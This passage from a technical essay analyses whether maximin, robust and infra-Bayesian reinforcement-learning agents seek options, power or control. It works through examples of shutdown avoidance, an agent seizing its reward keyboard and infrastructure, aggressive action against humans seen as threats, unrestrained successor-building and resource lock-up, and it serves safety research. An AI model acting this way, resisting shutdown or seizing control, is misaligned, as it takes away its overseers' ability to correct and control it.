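The other way to soften maximin is to limit nature. Entropy regularization, a common technique in reinforcement learning, does this. The agent maximizes its expected reward plus α times the entropy of its action choices. Entropy is 0 if the agent always takes the same action and log k if it chooses among k actions with equal probability, so a larger α rewards the agent more for acting unpredictably.

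*Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) proves that this sum equals the policy's worst expected reward over a certain set of altered reward functions. Nature picks from this set knowing the policy's probabilities. In the paper's simplest example, two actions have rewards of 2 and 1. With α = 1, the best policy takes the first action 73% of the time, and under the worst permitted rewards both actions give 2.31.

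It is strange for a worst case to be better than the original rewards. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, trace this to the use of entropy. They show that nature can only raise rewards in this version, and that the original reward function isn't even in the permitted set. They propose replacing the entropy bonus with a penalty of α times the policy's KL divergence from a reference policy π₀. If Δ(x) is the amount by which nature lowers the reward for action x, its budget at each state is

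Σ π₀(x) exp(Δ(x)/α) ≤ 1.

Nature can now lower some rewards only if it raises others. The choice that hurts the agent most is Δ(x) = α log(π(x)/π₀(x)), which lowers the reward for any action the agent takes more often than the reference policy does. With a uniform reference policy, the best policy in the example still takes the first action 73% of the time, but the worst case now lowers that action's reward from 2 to 1.62 and raises the other's from 1 to 1.62. Both versions leave the agent indifferent between the two actions, as is usual when a player randomizes against an opponent.

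A larger α gives nature a larger budget. In another example from Brekelmans and colleagues, two actions have rewards of 1.1 and 0.8. At α = 0.1, their formulas give a policy that takes the better action 95% of the time and guarantees a value of 1.04. At α = 10, the policy takes the two actions almost equally often, and the guaranteed value falls to 0.95.

They also trained agents in a grid world with a reward of 5 for reaching a pill and −1 for stepping in water. Next to the pill, the worst-case change lowered the reward for moving towards it and raised the reward for moving towards the water. With a large α, the agent spread its actions widely and withstood larger reward reductions, but its guaranteed value was lower than with a small α, where it behaved almost deterministically.

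Eysenbach and Levine had a simulated robot insert a peg into a hole, and searched for the most harmful displacement of the hole. Agents trained with and without the entropy bonus both succeeded almost every time when the displacement was small. At 1.5 and 2 centimeters, only the agent trained with the bonus still succeeded, and beyond that both failed. The agent trained with the bonus had learned many routes to the hole, whereas the other always used the same one. In a similar test, the researchers moved a puck partway through a pushing task, and only the agent with the largest entropy coefficient α coped with larger shifts.

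These tests changed the environment, not the rewards, and a separate theorem covers environment changes. To test changed rewards, Eysenbach and Levine evaluated agents on four standard control tasks under the worst reward function in the permitted set. Only the entropy-regularized agents did well. This is weak evidence, because those agents were trained to maximize exactly that worst-case expected reward.

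### Whether the entropy bonus is a taste for power

Suppose that a, b and c each pay once on arrival, after which the episode ends. If the options at a state are worth v(x), the best policy there has a guaranteed value of

α log(Σ π₀(x) exp(v(x)/α)).

For the entropy bonus, we replace every π₀(x) with 1. So k options worth v each have a total value of v + α log k under the entropy bonus. Under divergence from an even policy, π₀(x) is 1/k and the total is just v. With α = 1, the values are:

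| Options at the state | Entropy bonus | Divergence from an even policy |
|---|---|---|
| One worth 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Two worth 5 | 5.69 | 5 |
| Ten worth 5 | 7.30 | 5 |
| One worth 5, nine worth 0 | 5.06 | 2.76 |

The entropy bonus makes ten options that lead to the same reward more valuable than one such option. The divergence penalty does not, and it makes useless options harmful. If nine of ten options are worthless, a uniform reference policy usually takes one of them, so an agent that concentrates on the good option departs far from the reference policy and gives nature more room to lower its reward.

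The difference determines whether the original theorem survives, because the proof by swapping needs a larger menu to be worth at least as much as a smaller one inside it. This holds under the entropy bonus, so the richer side is still worth at least as much for most reward functions. It fails under divergence from an even policy, and the tendency can reverse. Suppose one of a, b and c has reward 0 and the others have reward 1. If a has reward 1, the junction offers 0 and 1, which is worth only 0.62 under the divergence penalty with α = 1. Left is therefore strictly better in two of the three arrangements, whereas right is strictly better in all three under the entropy bonus.

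The entropy bonus depends on the number of actions, not the number of outcomes, so it is not a preference for power. Suppose an agent in a must press one of two buttons before it is paid, and both do the same thing. Entropy then adds α log 2 on the left as well, and the junction loses its advantage. If α = 1, a pays 1, and the junction offers 0 and 1, left is worth 1.69 and right 1.31. Brekelmans and colleagues note that entropy and divergence from an even policy lead to the same optimal policy, which holds in their model because every state has the same set of actions. Turner and colleagues' model also gives every state the same set of actions, so there the entropy bonus does not by itself favor states with more outcomes. Adding a second button with the same effect does not change POWER, because both buttons lead to the same state visits.

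The interpretation as protection against an adversary also gives no general reason to favor options. In a dead end, where the agent has only one action, the budget becomes exp(Δ/α) ≤ 1, so nature cannot lower the reward at all. In the joint set with Euclidean distance, spreading visits over more outcomes protected the agent because nature could lower the reward of a lone outcome by the full budget. Whether hedging makes the richer side attractive therefore depends on whether the adversary can also attack the poorer side.

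The choice of reference policy can also introduce a preference for options. Suppose a gives a reward of 5, b and c each give 4.5, and α = 1. Without duplicate buttons, an agent with the entropy bonus goes right with probability 0.55. With a divergence penalty and a reference policy that chooses uniformly among the actions at every state, the probability is 0.38. If the reference policy instead goes right with probability 2/3, so that it reaches each of the three outcomes equally often, the probability is again 0.55.

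## When the goal is fixed and the environment is uncertain

When the environment rather than the reward is uncertain, nature changes where the agent ends up instead of what the outcomes are worth to it. A state can then have many possible futures that the agent can't choose among, so the theorems need a more careful definition of an option.

### Robust Markov decision processes

Planners usually estimate transition probabilities from data, and a policy that is optimal for the estimates can do badly if they are wrong. *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) and *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005) show how a maximin agent should plan instead. For each state s and action a, the agent has a set P(s, a) of probability distributions over the next state that it considers possible, and nature picks one. This model is called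 a robust Markov decision process.

Suppose the sets are rectangular, across actions as well as states. Let V(s) be the highest expected total that the agent can guarantee from state s. These values satisfy the robust Bellman equation:

V(s) = r(s) + γ × max over a of (min over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′)V(s′)).

The agent chooses an action, nature chooses the least favorable distribution from the set for that action, and the next state is drawn from that distribution. If every set contains only one distribution, this is the ordinary equation for an agent that knows its environment.

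Iyengar shows that randomizing does not help this agent. Nature chooses a distribution separately for each action, so a mix of actions guarantees only the average of what each action guarantees alone. For the same reason, it makes no difference whether the agent or nature moves first. Grand-Clément explains that nature can choose the worst distribution for every action in advance, without adapting to the agent's policy.

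In this model, nature may pick a new distribution each time the agent returns to a state. That seems too pessimistic if the environment is unknown but fixed. Iyengar proves that any policy that ignores the past guarantees the same value in both cases, but adds that such policies are not optimal against a fixed environment, which seems wrong if "optimal" refers to the guarantee. In *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, a short version of their work, Nilim and El Ghaoui report that policies that change over time guarantee no more than stationary ones, even if the environment is fixed. In some fixed environment, the agent can get no more than V(s) even if it knows which environment it is in, so learning can help only in more favorable environments.

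Robust planning is also easy to compute, unlike minimax regret. For several natural choices of the sets, the recursion takes barely more computation than the ordinary one. In a path-planning example, Nilim and El Ghaoui found that the robust strategy had a much better worst-case expected travel time than the ordinary one, even with a crude guess at the amount of uncertainty. This is evidence that robust planning protects against bad environments, but it does not show that robust planners prefer routes with more alternatives.

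### The agent's options and nature's

The value an agent can guarantee never falls when the agent gains an action and never rises when nature gains a transition. To prove this, let T be the right-hand side of the robust Bellman equation, viewed as a function from one list of values to another. Grand-Clément proves that raising some of T's input values never lowers any of its output values, and that applying T repeatedly to any list converges to V, the values that solve the equation.

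1. Start with the values V of the original process, so that TV = V.
2. Give the agent an extra action in some state, and call the new right-hand side T⁺. It takes a maximum over more actions, so T⁺V ≥ TV = V in every state.
3. Apply T⁺ repeatedly. By the first property, the values never fall at any step. By the second, they approach the values of the new process, which are therefore at least V.
4. Now give nature an extra transition instead, and call the new right-hand side T⁻. It takes a minimum over more distributions, so T⁻V ≤ V. Repeating it never raises the values, so those of the new process are at most V.

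Both facts hold for every reward function, not just for most. But many changes in the real world give new moves to both the agent and its environment. For example, an unlocked door lets the agent out and other people in, so the two facts don't determine whether it raises or lowers the guarantee.

Tarsney's decision trees have nodes where the agent chooses and nodes where chance decides with known probabilities. A robust decision process also has points where nature chooses. "Option-rich" is therefore ambiguous, because many outcomes can follow from a state whether the agent, chance or nature selects among them.

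In the left-right example with uniform rewards, the junction has a POWER of 2/3 because the agent chooses between b and c. If a fair coin flip determined the outcome instead, the average would be 1/2, the same as for a alone. If nature chose, the agent would get the lower reward, which averages 1/3. A robust version of POWER is the mean, over reward functions, of the value the agent can guarantee in an uncertain environment.

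### The swapping proof with nature in the game

In the original proof, each option is a single list of visits. In an uncertain environment, a policy produces a set of such lists, one for each possible environment. Under a given reward function, the policy guarantees the lowest value of any list in its set.

Let A be the poorer menu and B the richer one, where each item on a menu is now a set of lists. Let safe(A, r) be the highest guarantee that A offers under reward function r. Suppose a swap φ turns every set in A into a set in B, with exactly the same lists apart from the relabeling.

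1. Relabeling lists and rewards together changes no values, so the lowest value in each set also stays the same. So safe(A, r) equals the highest guarantee in the copy of A under φr.
2. B contains the copy, and any further sets in B only give the agent more to choose from. Hence safe(A, r) ≤ safe(B, φr), for every r.
3. The rest follows as in the original proof. If r strictly favors A, then safe(A, φr) ≤ safe(B, r) < safe(A, r) ≤ safe(B, φr), so its swapped partner strictly favors B.

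So for most reward functions, the richer side guarantees at least as much as the poorer side. The proof never uses how nature's choices at different states are related, so the set does not need to be rectangular. The proof extends to robust POWER the same way the original does to POWER.

The copy may give nature fewer choices than the original, because removing lists from a set cannot lower its minimum value, but it must not give nature more. Uncertainty that affects both sides equally is harmless. If nature can divert the agent on the left from a to some other outcome, an action on the right that nature can divert in the same way is still an exact copy.

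### Extra branches for nature

If nature controls the junction, the original result reverses. Suppose again that a, b and c have rewards 10, 5 and 0 in some order and that the agent maximizes its average reward. Going right guarantees only the lower of the rewards at b and c. Left is better in the four orders where a has 10 or 5, and right is better only in the two where a has 0. The outcomes b and c can still follow from going right, and each is a copy of a, but the agent can't choose between them. Its only option on the right is the set containing both, which is not a copy of the set containing a alone.

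More actions may or may not make up for nature's branches. Suppose the left has one safe outcome and the right has several actions. Each action leads to its own outcome, but nature may divert the agent to a second one, which is either separate for each action or shared by all of them. The table gives the share of each orbit in which right is strictly better, when all rewards are different.

| Actions on the right | No diversion | Separate second outcomes | One shared second outcome |
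|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.49 |

With two actions and separate second outcomes, four outcomes can follow on the right and only one on the left, yet left is better in 64 of the 120 orders of five rewards. With a third action, right is better in most orders. If the actions share a second outcome, right is better in fewer than half of the orders however many actions there are, because it can win only if the shared outcome has a higher reward than a. For m actions, the fraction of orders in which right is better is 1/2 − 1/((m + 1)(m + 2)). A single action that nature cannot divert is enough to restore the theorem, since it provides an exact copy of a.

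One argument that agents tend to avoid shutdown is that staying on offers a copy of what shutdown offers, and more. For a maximin agent, the argument also requires a way of staying on that the environment cannot disrupt. If some accident could ruin every plan for staying on in the same way, the agent prefers shutdown for more than half of the reward functions in each orbit with distinct rewards.

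In the extreme case, nature can switch the agent off whatever the agent does. Staying on then guarantees at most the long-run reward of being off, so no reward function makes it strictly better than shutdown. The agent therefore has no reason to stay on unless it can prevent others from switching it off.

### The bridge example

Suppose the agent must cross a river. Crossing the one bridge on the left is worth 10, crossing either of the two bridges on the right is worth 8, and failing to cross is worth 0. At most one of the three bridges is closed. The agent sees which bridges are open only after it has gone left or right, and it cannot turn back.

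Going left guarantees 0, because nature may close the only bridge there. Going right guarantees 8, because at least one of the two bridges will be open. Under the robust Bellman equation without discounting, the maximin agent compares min(10, 0) on the left with min(8, 8, 8) on the right, and goes right. The three 8s are the values when the first bridge is closed, when the second is closed, and when neither is.

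An agent that thinks the left bridge has a 5% chance of being closed expects 9.5 from going left and 8 from going right, so it goes left. It would go left for any chance below 20%. In this case, planning for the worst makes the side with more options more attractive.

The result depends on what nature can do:

- If the left bridge can never close, left guarantees 10 and the maximin agent goes left.
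- If nature can close all three bridges, every route guarantees 0 and the agent is indifferent.
- If the agent must choose a bridge before it learns which is closed, each bridge guarantees 0. With randomization it can guarantee about 5.71, by choosing the left bridge with probability 2/7 and each right one with probability 5/14. (This assumes that nature closes a bridge before the agent draws one.)

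An analyst who treats the three closures as independent can produce the second case by accident. Rigter and colleagues also point out this danger.

The two agents also value spare bridges differently. If nature may close one bridge, the maximin agent values a second bridge on the right at 8 and a third at 0. An agent that thinks each bridge has an independent 5% chance of closing expects 7.6 from one bridge, so a second adds 0.38 and a third adds 0.02.

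The two agents differ in what they assume is known about the probability of closure. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, explains that the usual robust approach is averse to ignorance about the environment but neutral towards chance within it. A maximin agent that knew the left bridge had exactly a 5% chance of being closed would therefore go left too. If it knew only that the chance was between 0 and 30%, it would plan for 30%, value left at 7, and go right.

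Iyengar describes how to get such ranges from data by including every distribution whose KL divergence from the observed frequencies is below a limit. The limit depends on the number of observations and the desired confidence level. Suppose the left bridge was closed on one of 20 days. At 95% confidence, the set includes chances of closure up to about 17%, so going left guarantees 8.3 and the agent goes left. At 99%, the set includes chances up to about 22%, so going left guarantees only 7.8 and the agent goes right. These figures are rough because the formula assumes a large sample. The analyst's choice of confidence level alone can therefore determine whether the agent keeps a spare bridge.

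### What control is worth

The agent can also protect itself by limiting what nature can do. Suppose it could pay to have the left bridge guarded, so that nobody can close it. This removes one of nature's transitions, and removing a transition never lowers the agent's guarantee.

If there were no other way across, the guard would raise the guarantee from 0 to 10, so it would be worth 10 to the maximin agent. It would be worth only 0.5 to the agent that gives closure a 5% chance, because it would raise that agent's expected value by 0.5. In general, preventing a loss of L that has probability q is worth qL to an agent that maximizes expected value and up to L to the maximin agent. The gap grows as the loss becomes less likely. The maximin agent might value preventing a one-in-a-million loss a million times as much as the other agent does.

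The maximin agent does not always pay more, however.

| Situation | Guarantee without the guard | Guarantee with a free guard | Most the maximin agent pays | Most the 5% agent pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No other way across | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Two spare bridges worth 8 each | 8 | 10 | 2 | 0.50 |
| No other way across, and a flood could also close the bridge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.48 |
| No other way across, and the guard could start a fight worth −5 | 0 | −5 | refuses it | 0.35 |

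With spare bridges on the right, the maximin agent can already guarantee 8, so the guard adds only 2. Having more options of its own partly replaces having control over others. The agent that expects to go left anyway still gives up 0.5, because it has no use for the spare bridges.

In the third row, the flood also has a 5% chance, independently of the other danger. Guarding against only one danger doesn't improve the worst case, though the maximin agent would give up as much as 10 to remove both. The other agent values each reduction separately.

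In the last row, the 5% agent thinks the fight has a 1% chance of happening but still accepts the guard, because doing so raises its expected value from 9.5 to 9.85. The maximin agent refuses even a free guard, because its worst case would then be the fight, which is worse than failing to cross. Worst-case reasoning therefore favors gaining control only when the attempt is safe.

### From robust plans to control of resources

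Levinstein and Rushing mainly ask whether an AI system that wants robust plans would also try to control resources. They distinguish three forms of power. Goal-robust power helps an agent achieve its actual goal as circumstances change, while goal-agnostic power would help with many goals. Resource control is the ability to allocate or withhold things that matter to humanity, including other people's decisions and movements. They consider resource control the form most relevant to existential risk.

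One argument is that pursuing goal-robust power is generally rational for an agent with a distant goal. For example, a chess player takes control of the center early without knowing how the game will develop. There are exceptions, such as a fragile plan with a small chance of extreme success. An agent that maximizes expected reward might choose that plan, but a maximin agent would not if a safer plan had a better worst case. The link between having a distant goal and wanting robustness is therefore stronger for the maximin agent.

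Levinstein and Rushing doubt that robustness leads to control of resources, because a plan's robustness depends on the agent's goal and abilities. A mathematician would cross the street for $10 million, but she might not give up much of her life to get rich. A system built to calculate digits of π could try to seize chip factories, or it might find it more reliable to ensure that an economy exists that can keep producing and improving chips. Turner and colleagues, in a passage that Thorstad quotes, conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Levinstein and Rushing instead recommend agnosticism, and put the probability that an advanced system would pursue power in a way that poses an existential threat at about 25%.

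Levinstein and Rushing's argument compares possible means informally, without committing to a decision rule. The bridge calculations mostly support their doubt, since an agent with spare routes gains less from controlling any one of them. The doubt is weakest where other people could cause a large loss and the agent has no spare route. Levinstein and Rushing accept that an AI might take aggressive measures if it saw humans, or another AI that humans might create, as a genuine threat to its survival. The strength of this motive depends on how likely the threat is if the agent maximizes expected reward, whereas a maximin agent needs only to consider the threat possible.

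Seizing control also gives other people reasons and opportunities to resist, which adds to the possible outcomes that the agent's worst case must cover. A maximin agent would attempt it only if the worst result of trying were better than the worst result of leaving others alone. An agent that expects to lose everything if it does nothing would easily meet this condition, but an agent already guaranteed a tolerable outcome often would not.

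## Learning agents that assume the worst

The examples so far fixed the ambiguity set in advance. A learning agent builds its set from experience, so its actions affect what it remains unsure about. Two detailed designs of this kind are a pessimistic agent that relies on a mentor and infra-Bayesian agents. Their definitions largely determine whether they keep their options open, though neither design was meant to test this.

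### A pessimist with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent with a countable list of world-models. Each model gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward, given the agent's next action and the history so far. The agent gives every model a prior weight and updates the weights by Bayes' rule.

At each step, the agent keeps the most probable models until their combined weight exceeds a threshold β. If three models have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it keeps two of them when β is 0.8 and all three when β is 0.95. It then picks the policy with the highest minimum expected return over the kept models. This is the maximin rule with a learned ambiguity set, and a higher β makes the agent more pessimistic.

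Pessimism discourages exploration, so the agent can let a mentor choose its next action. The mentor may be a human or a policy known to be safe. To decide whether to defer, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their weights, and calculates the reward that mentor would get in that world. It defers if this reward exceeds its own guarantee by more than a random positive margin, or if its own guarantee is 0.

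The performance results assume that the true world-model and the mentor's policy are both on the agent's lists, and that actual rewards, on a scale from 0 to 1, never fall below some fixed positive number. Under these assumptions, with probability 1, the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and the probability of deferring to the mentor falls to 0. Cohen and Hutter give no rate for either result.

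The agent can also outperform its mentor. In one example, choosing heads gives a reward of 1 and choosing tails gives 1/2, but the mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin. In the long run, the agent chooses heads more than half the time, whatever β is.

### The theorem on respecting precedent

The main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. An event is a set of histories that each end with an action, and the agent causes the event when its action completes one of them. Suppose that a program within certain limits on time and memory can recognize event E. Then, with probability at least

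1 − (1 − β)/(c · w),

the agent is never the one that causes E for the first time. Here w is the prior weight of the true world-model, and c is a positive constant that depends on E. The designers don't have to define E, but they do need a bound on how hard it is to recognize.

1. Change the true world-model so that all rewards are 0 forever once E happens. Call the result the doomsday model. It is also on the agent's list, because a program can recognize E within the limits. The constant c is its prior weight divided by w.
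2. Until E happens, the two models make the same predictions. Every observation supports them equally, so the ratio of their weights stays at c.
3. The weight of the true model rarely falls far. For any k above 1, the probability that it ever drops to w/k or lower is at most 1/k.
4. If the doomsday model's weight exceeds 1 − β, the agent must keep it, because all the other models together weigh less than β.
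5. Any policy that causes E at the next step then guarantees 0. If another policy guarantees more, the agent prefers it. If none does, the agent defers to the mentor.

Setting k = c · w/(1 − β) gives the bound.

The required pessimism can be extreme. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, a 99% guarantee requires β to be within one ten-millionth of 1. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the true model gains weight. If its weight reached 0.5, β would only have to be within five millionths of 1.

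The fifth step, and therefore the theorem, also relies on the agent not randomizing. Cohen and Hutter consider only deterministic policies and state that one of them is always optimal. That is true for a single world-model, but not always when the agent maximizes its minimum value over several. Suppose the agent must choose once between a familiar act and an unprecedented one. Under the doomsday model, the familiar act is worth 0.5 and the unprecedented one 0. Under another model, they are worth 0.1 and 1. Without randomizing, the agent takes the familiar act and guarantees 0.1. It could guarantee about 0.36 by taking the unprecedented act with probability 2/7.

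### Why more options don't make up for novelty

In the left-right example, suppose the agent has often gone left, where a gives a reward of 0.4, and nobody has ever gone right. If β is high enough, the agent keeps a model in which every reward after a move to the right is 0. The agent's worst-case value for going right is then 0, regardless of how many outcomes it leads to or what their actual rewards are. Swapping the rewards of a and b doesn't change the agent's choice, so the rule is not retargetable and the original argument for favoring the junction does not apply.

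This changes once the mentor has gone right and received a positive reward, because the observation rules out that doomsday model. If all the remaining models agree about every available course of action, the agent is an ordinary maximizer and the original theorems apply again.

Cohen and Hutter derive the corollary that, with the same probability as in the theorem, causing an unprecedented event is useless to the agent as an instrumental goal, because no policy has a positive guarantee after causing one. This includes gaining control in an unprecedented way, provided a program within the limits can recognize it.

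They also offer an informal argument that does not depend on doomsday models. Suppose an operator rates the agent by typing numbers on a keyboard. In one world-model, rewards depend on the operator's satisfaction, and in another they depend on which keys are pressed. Under the second model, the agent would do best to seize the keyboard and prevent anyone from taking it back, which could require control over a great deal of infrastructure.

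Suppose ordinary work is worth 0.7 under both models, while seizing the keyboard is worth 1 under the keyboard model and 0 under the satisfaction model. An agent that gives the keyboard model a weight of 0.8 and maximizes expected reward seizes the keyboard, because doing so has an expected reward of 0.8, compared with 0.7 for working. A pessimist with the same weights and β = 0.9 keeps both models and goes on working. But at β = 0.75 it keeps only the keyboard model and seizes the keyboard too. Pessimism helps here only if the agent has thought of the satisfaction model and given it enough weight.

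### What precedent does not prevent

The theorem offers no protection once an event has happened. In a comment on a forum summary of the paper, Rohin Shah gives the example of a big red button, which the agent will probably never push unless it has seen the mentor push it. Actions that gain control often have such precedents. If the mentor has rented servers or changed passwords, the agent may do so too. Renting more than 1,000 servers could still be a new event with a short description, but an agent can gain a lot of control without causing any new event that is so easy to describe.

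In his summary of the paper, michaelcohen (2020) notes another gap. The theorem is about actions that cause E immediately. Taking an action that will eventually cause E is also an event, but it may be too hard to recognize for the theorem to cover it. The guarantee could therefore fail to cover a slow route to control even if it covered the final step. He also doubts how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to be confident it was safe.

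*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) obtains similar protection without the maximin rule. Its agent averages over its world-models. Actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent considers rewards as low as −L possible, and it hands control to a mentor whenever it expects −1 or less from its best policy. If L is 1,000, a 1% chance of receiving −L forever is enough to trigger this, since the expected value is then at most about −9. So an agent that maximizes expected value can be just as wary of novelty as a maximin agent if it thinks it has far more to lose than to gain.

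Their bound also shows how protection fades with repetition. The agent can cause the nth occurrence of E only if

n · log²(n + 1) > L · 2^(−K − C),

where the logarithm is binary, K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes E, and C is a constant. If the right-hand side is 1,000, for example, the first 36 occurrences must all come from mentors. They also prove a rate for performance: over T steps, the number of steps at which the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows no faster than roughly T^(2/3).

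Ebtekar and Cohen concede that the agent also avoids harmless novelty, including achievements beyond its mentors' abilities. It might also build a successor without the same restraints, which a mentor could be unable to stop. Both designs are idealized and would need approximations in practice. In *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, Suwandi (2026) gives a counterexample in which an approximation preserves the decisions about when to defer but not the avoidance of events.

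Avoiding unprecedented acts is also different from preferring to have little power. If the agent already runs a power grid, handing it back may be unprecedented, in which case a pessimistic agent would keep running the grid unless the mentor handed it back.

### Infra-Bayesian agents

Cohen and Hutter's results require the agent's list to include a complete and correct description of the world. This requirement is hard to meet when the world includes the agent itself and other agents at least as complex. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can instead describe just part of the world. For example, it can fix every second digit in a sequence at 0 and leave the other digits open.

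Formally, each hypothesis Hᵢ is a set of possible environments, and the agent gives it a prior weight wᵢ. In the simplest case, the value of a policy π is

Σ wᵢ × (min over e in Hᵢ of V(π, e)).

This average of worst cases reduces to ordinary Bayesian decision-making if every hypothesis contains only one environment, and to the maximin rule if there is only one hypothesis.

When the agent observes something, it scales each environment by the observation's probability in that environment. It also records the value it would have earned had it observed something else. This keeps its later choices consistent with the plan that was best at the start.

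A hypothesis that gives every policy the same worst case doesn't affect an infra-Bayesian agent's choice, because it adds the same amount to every policy's value. An agent that gives 5% weight to "anything could happen" therefore acts as if it had ruled that hypothesis out. Cohen and Hutter's agent, by contrast, defers to the mentor if it keeps a model in which all rewards are 0 whatever it does, because every policy then guarantees 0.

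### What the first implementation found

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* presents a proof of concept for problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses from the same actions and its choices never change its situation. Most of the tests use two-armed bandits, which are like slot machines with two levers and unknown odds. When given a single environment measure, and therefore no ambiguity, the infra-Bayesian agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian one.

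In another test, the first arm pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities may change every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always chooses the second arm, because 0.4 is the better guarantee, and would do so even if the first arm kept paying more. This is the rectangular case again, where only the lower bounds matter. The Bayesian agents in the comparison were each certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. A Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm, as the paper acknowledges, so this test is weak evidence for an advantage of infra-Bayesianism.

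The agent also faced Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts 10 in a closed box if it expects the agent to leave behind a second box containing 1. The agent left the second box behind whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55%, which is the best policy.

In the most informative test, the agent chooses between two arms without knowing which is which. One gives a reward with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In a risky world, the better arm is also a trap, with a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to which arm is better but not to whether the world is risky, while the Bayesian agents assign probabilities to both. The greedy Bayesian agent picks the arm with the highest expected reward. The Thompson sampling agent draws a hypothesis at random, according to the probabilities it has assigned, and acts on it.

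| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Its prior for a risky world | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 9.6 | 0.040 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 99% | 9.6 | 0.040 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson sampling | 99% | 28.8 | 0.075 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 609.6 | 0.650 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson sampling | 1% | 595.2 | 0.645 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 39.6 | 0 |
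| 1% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 0.4 | 0.015 |
| 1% | Bayesian, Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.6 | 0.015 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a greedy Bayesian agent with the right prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. But when most worlds were safe, its median regret was about 100 times that of the greedy Bayesian agent. Judging by the figures, each run seems to have lasted 100 pulls. If so, the median infra-Bayesian agent chose the worse arm in a safe world 99 times out of 100, adding 0.4 to its regret each time.

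An agent can find out whether the better arm is trapped only by pulling it. A cautious agent avoids that arm, so it stays uncertain and remains cautious. Cohen and Hutter's mentor addresses this problem by trying things the agent would not. These tests don't show whether an infra-Bayesian agent would seek states with more options, because no action in them changes what the agent can do next.

### Would it destroy resources?

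In an online discussion of infra-Bayesianism, a reader asked what could limit nature in a way that depends on the agent's actions. If the only rule is that the next position on a chessboard must be legal, nature can answer every move with checkmate, so all moves are equally bad. The reader suggested that resource limits would be different, because if nature needs energy to do harm, the agent can reduce the harm nature is able to do by burning energy. A maximin agent might therefore want to destroy resources to keep nature from using them.

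One of the theory's developers replied that "nature" is only a way of speaking about the minimum in the formula, not a real opponent. The agent would be using resources to guard against bad outcomes, which is ordinary risk aversion. The developer added that an agent that gives enough weight to the hypothesis that the world is normal would act normally.

In a small example that supports part of this reply, the agent has a stock of fuel that it can leave in the open, burn, or lock up so that no one else can use it.

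| What may be true | Leave it | Burn it | Lock it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world is normal | 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Unsecured fuel leads to disaster | 0 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Burning or locking up fuel provokes retaliation | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

If the first two rows are the only possibilities and each is a separate hypothesis, the agent leaves the fuel alone as long as disaster has a weight below 0.1, which agrees with the developer's reply. But if both possibilities belong to the same hypothesis, leaving the fuel alone guarantees 0, burning it guarantees 0.4 and locking it up guarantees 0.9, so the agent locks it up, however unlikely an outsider thinks disaster is.

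The maximin agent's preference for locking up the fuel differs from ordinary risk aversion. An agent that gave disaster a 1% chance and valued each reward at its square root would leave the fuel where it was, because that option is worth 0.99 to it and locking the fuel up is worth about 0.95. The reply is right that nobody is there to be deprived of the fuel, but the maximin agent prefers to lock it up whether or not it believes it has an opponent.

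The example also suggests that the reader should have worried about the agent locking up the fuel rather than burning it. Burning the fuel is better for the agent than leaving it, but locking it up is better still, because the agent can then use it. A maximin agent has a reason to destroy resources only when it can't secure them without giving up too much.

### When assuming the worst favors control

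Adding the third row to the same hypothesis reverses the result. Leaving the fuel still guarantees 0, but both alternatives now guarantee −0.5, so the agent leaves it. The guard who might start a fight had the same effect in the bridge example. (This assumes that the agent may not use chance. If it may, it locks up the fuel with probability 5/12 and guarantees 0.375.)

The agent's choice also depends on how the designer groups the possibilities. Suppose the first two rows form one hypothesis and retaliation is a separate one with weight q. Leaving the fuel is then worth q and locking it up is worth 0.9 − 1.4q, so the agent locks it up whenever q is below 0.375. It assumes the worst about the danger of leaving the fuel but only averages over the danger of taking control, which biases it towards control.

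Let g be what the agent can guarantee without the controlling act, h its guarantee if the act works as intended, and k the worst result of any other consequences that the agent cannot rule out. When chance plays no role, an agent with a single ambiguity set takes control only if both h and k are greater than g. The first condition, h > g, means that the act removes the possibilities that made the original guarantee low, and so shrinks the part of the ambiguity set that can still hurt the agent. The second, k > g, is the earlier requirement that the attempt be safe, which fails if the act is too ambiguous.

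An unprecedented act fails the second condition whenever Cohen and Hutter's agent keeps the doomsday model for that act. The model sets k to 0, and g is never below 0 because rewards are never negative. An infra-Bayesian agent has no such built-in rule, so its choice depends on which consequences its hypotheses allow and how they are grouped.

Experience can also change which act is ambiguous. If the mentor has always locked up its fuel without trouble, the models make the same prediction about what happens when the agent does so. Leaving the fuel in the open then has no precedent, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent locks it up.

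## When options are held over time

An infra-Bayesian agent updates in a way that keeps it to the plan that was best at the start. A maximin agent that instead applies Bayes' rule to each possibility can later prefer a different plan, and an option it has kept can then make it worse off.

### An option worth paying to lose

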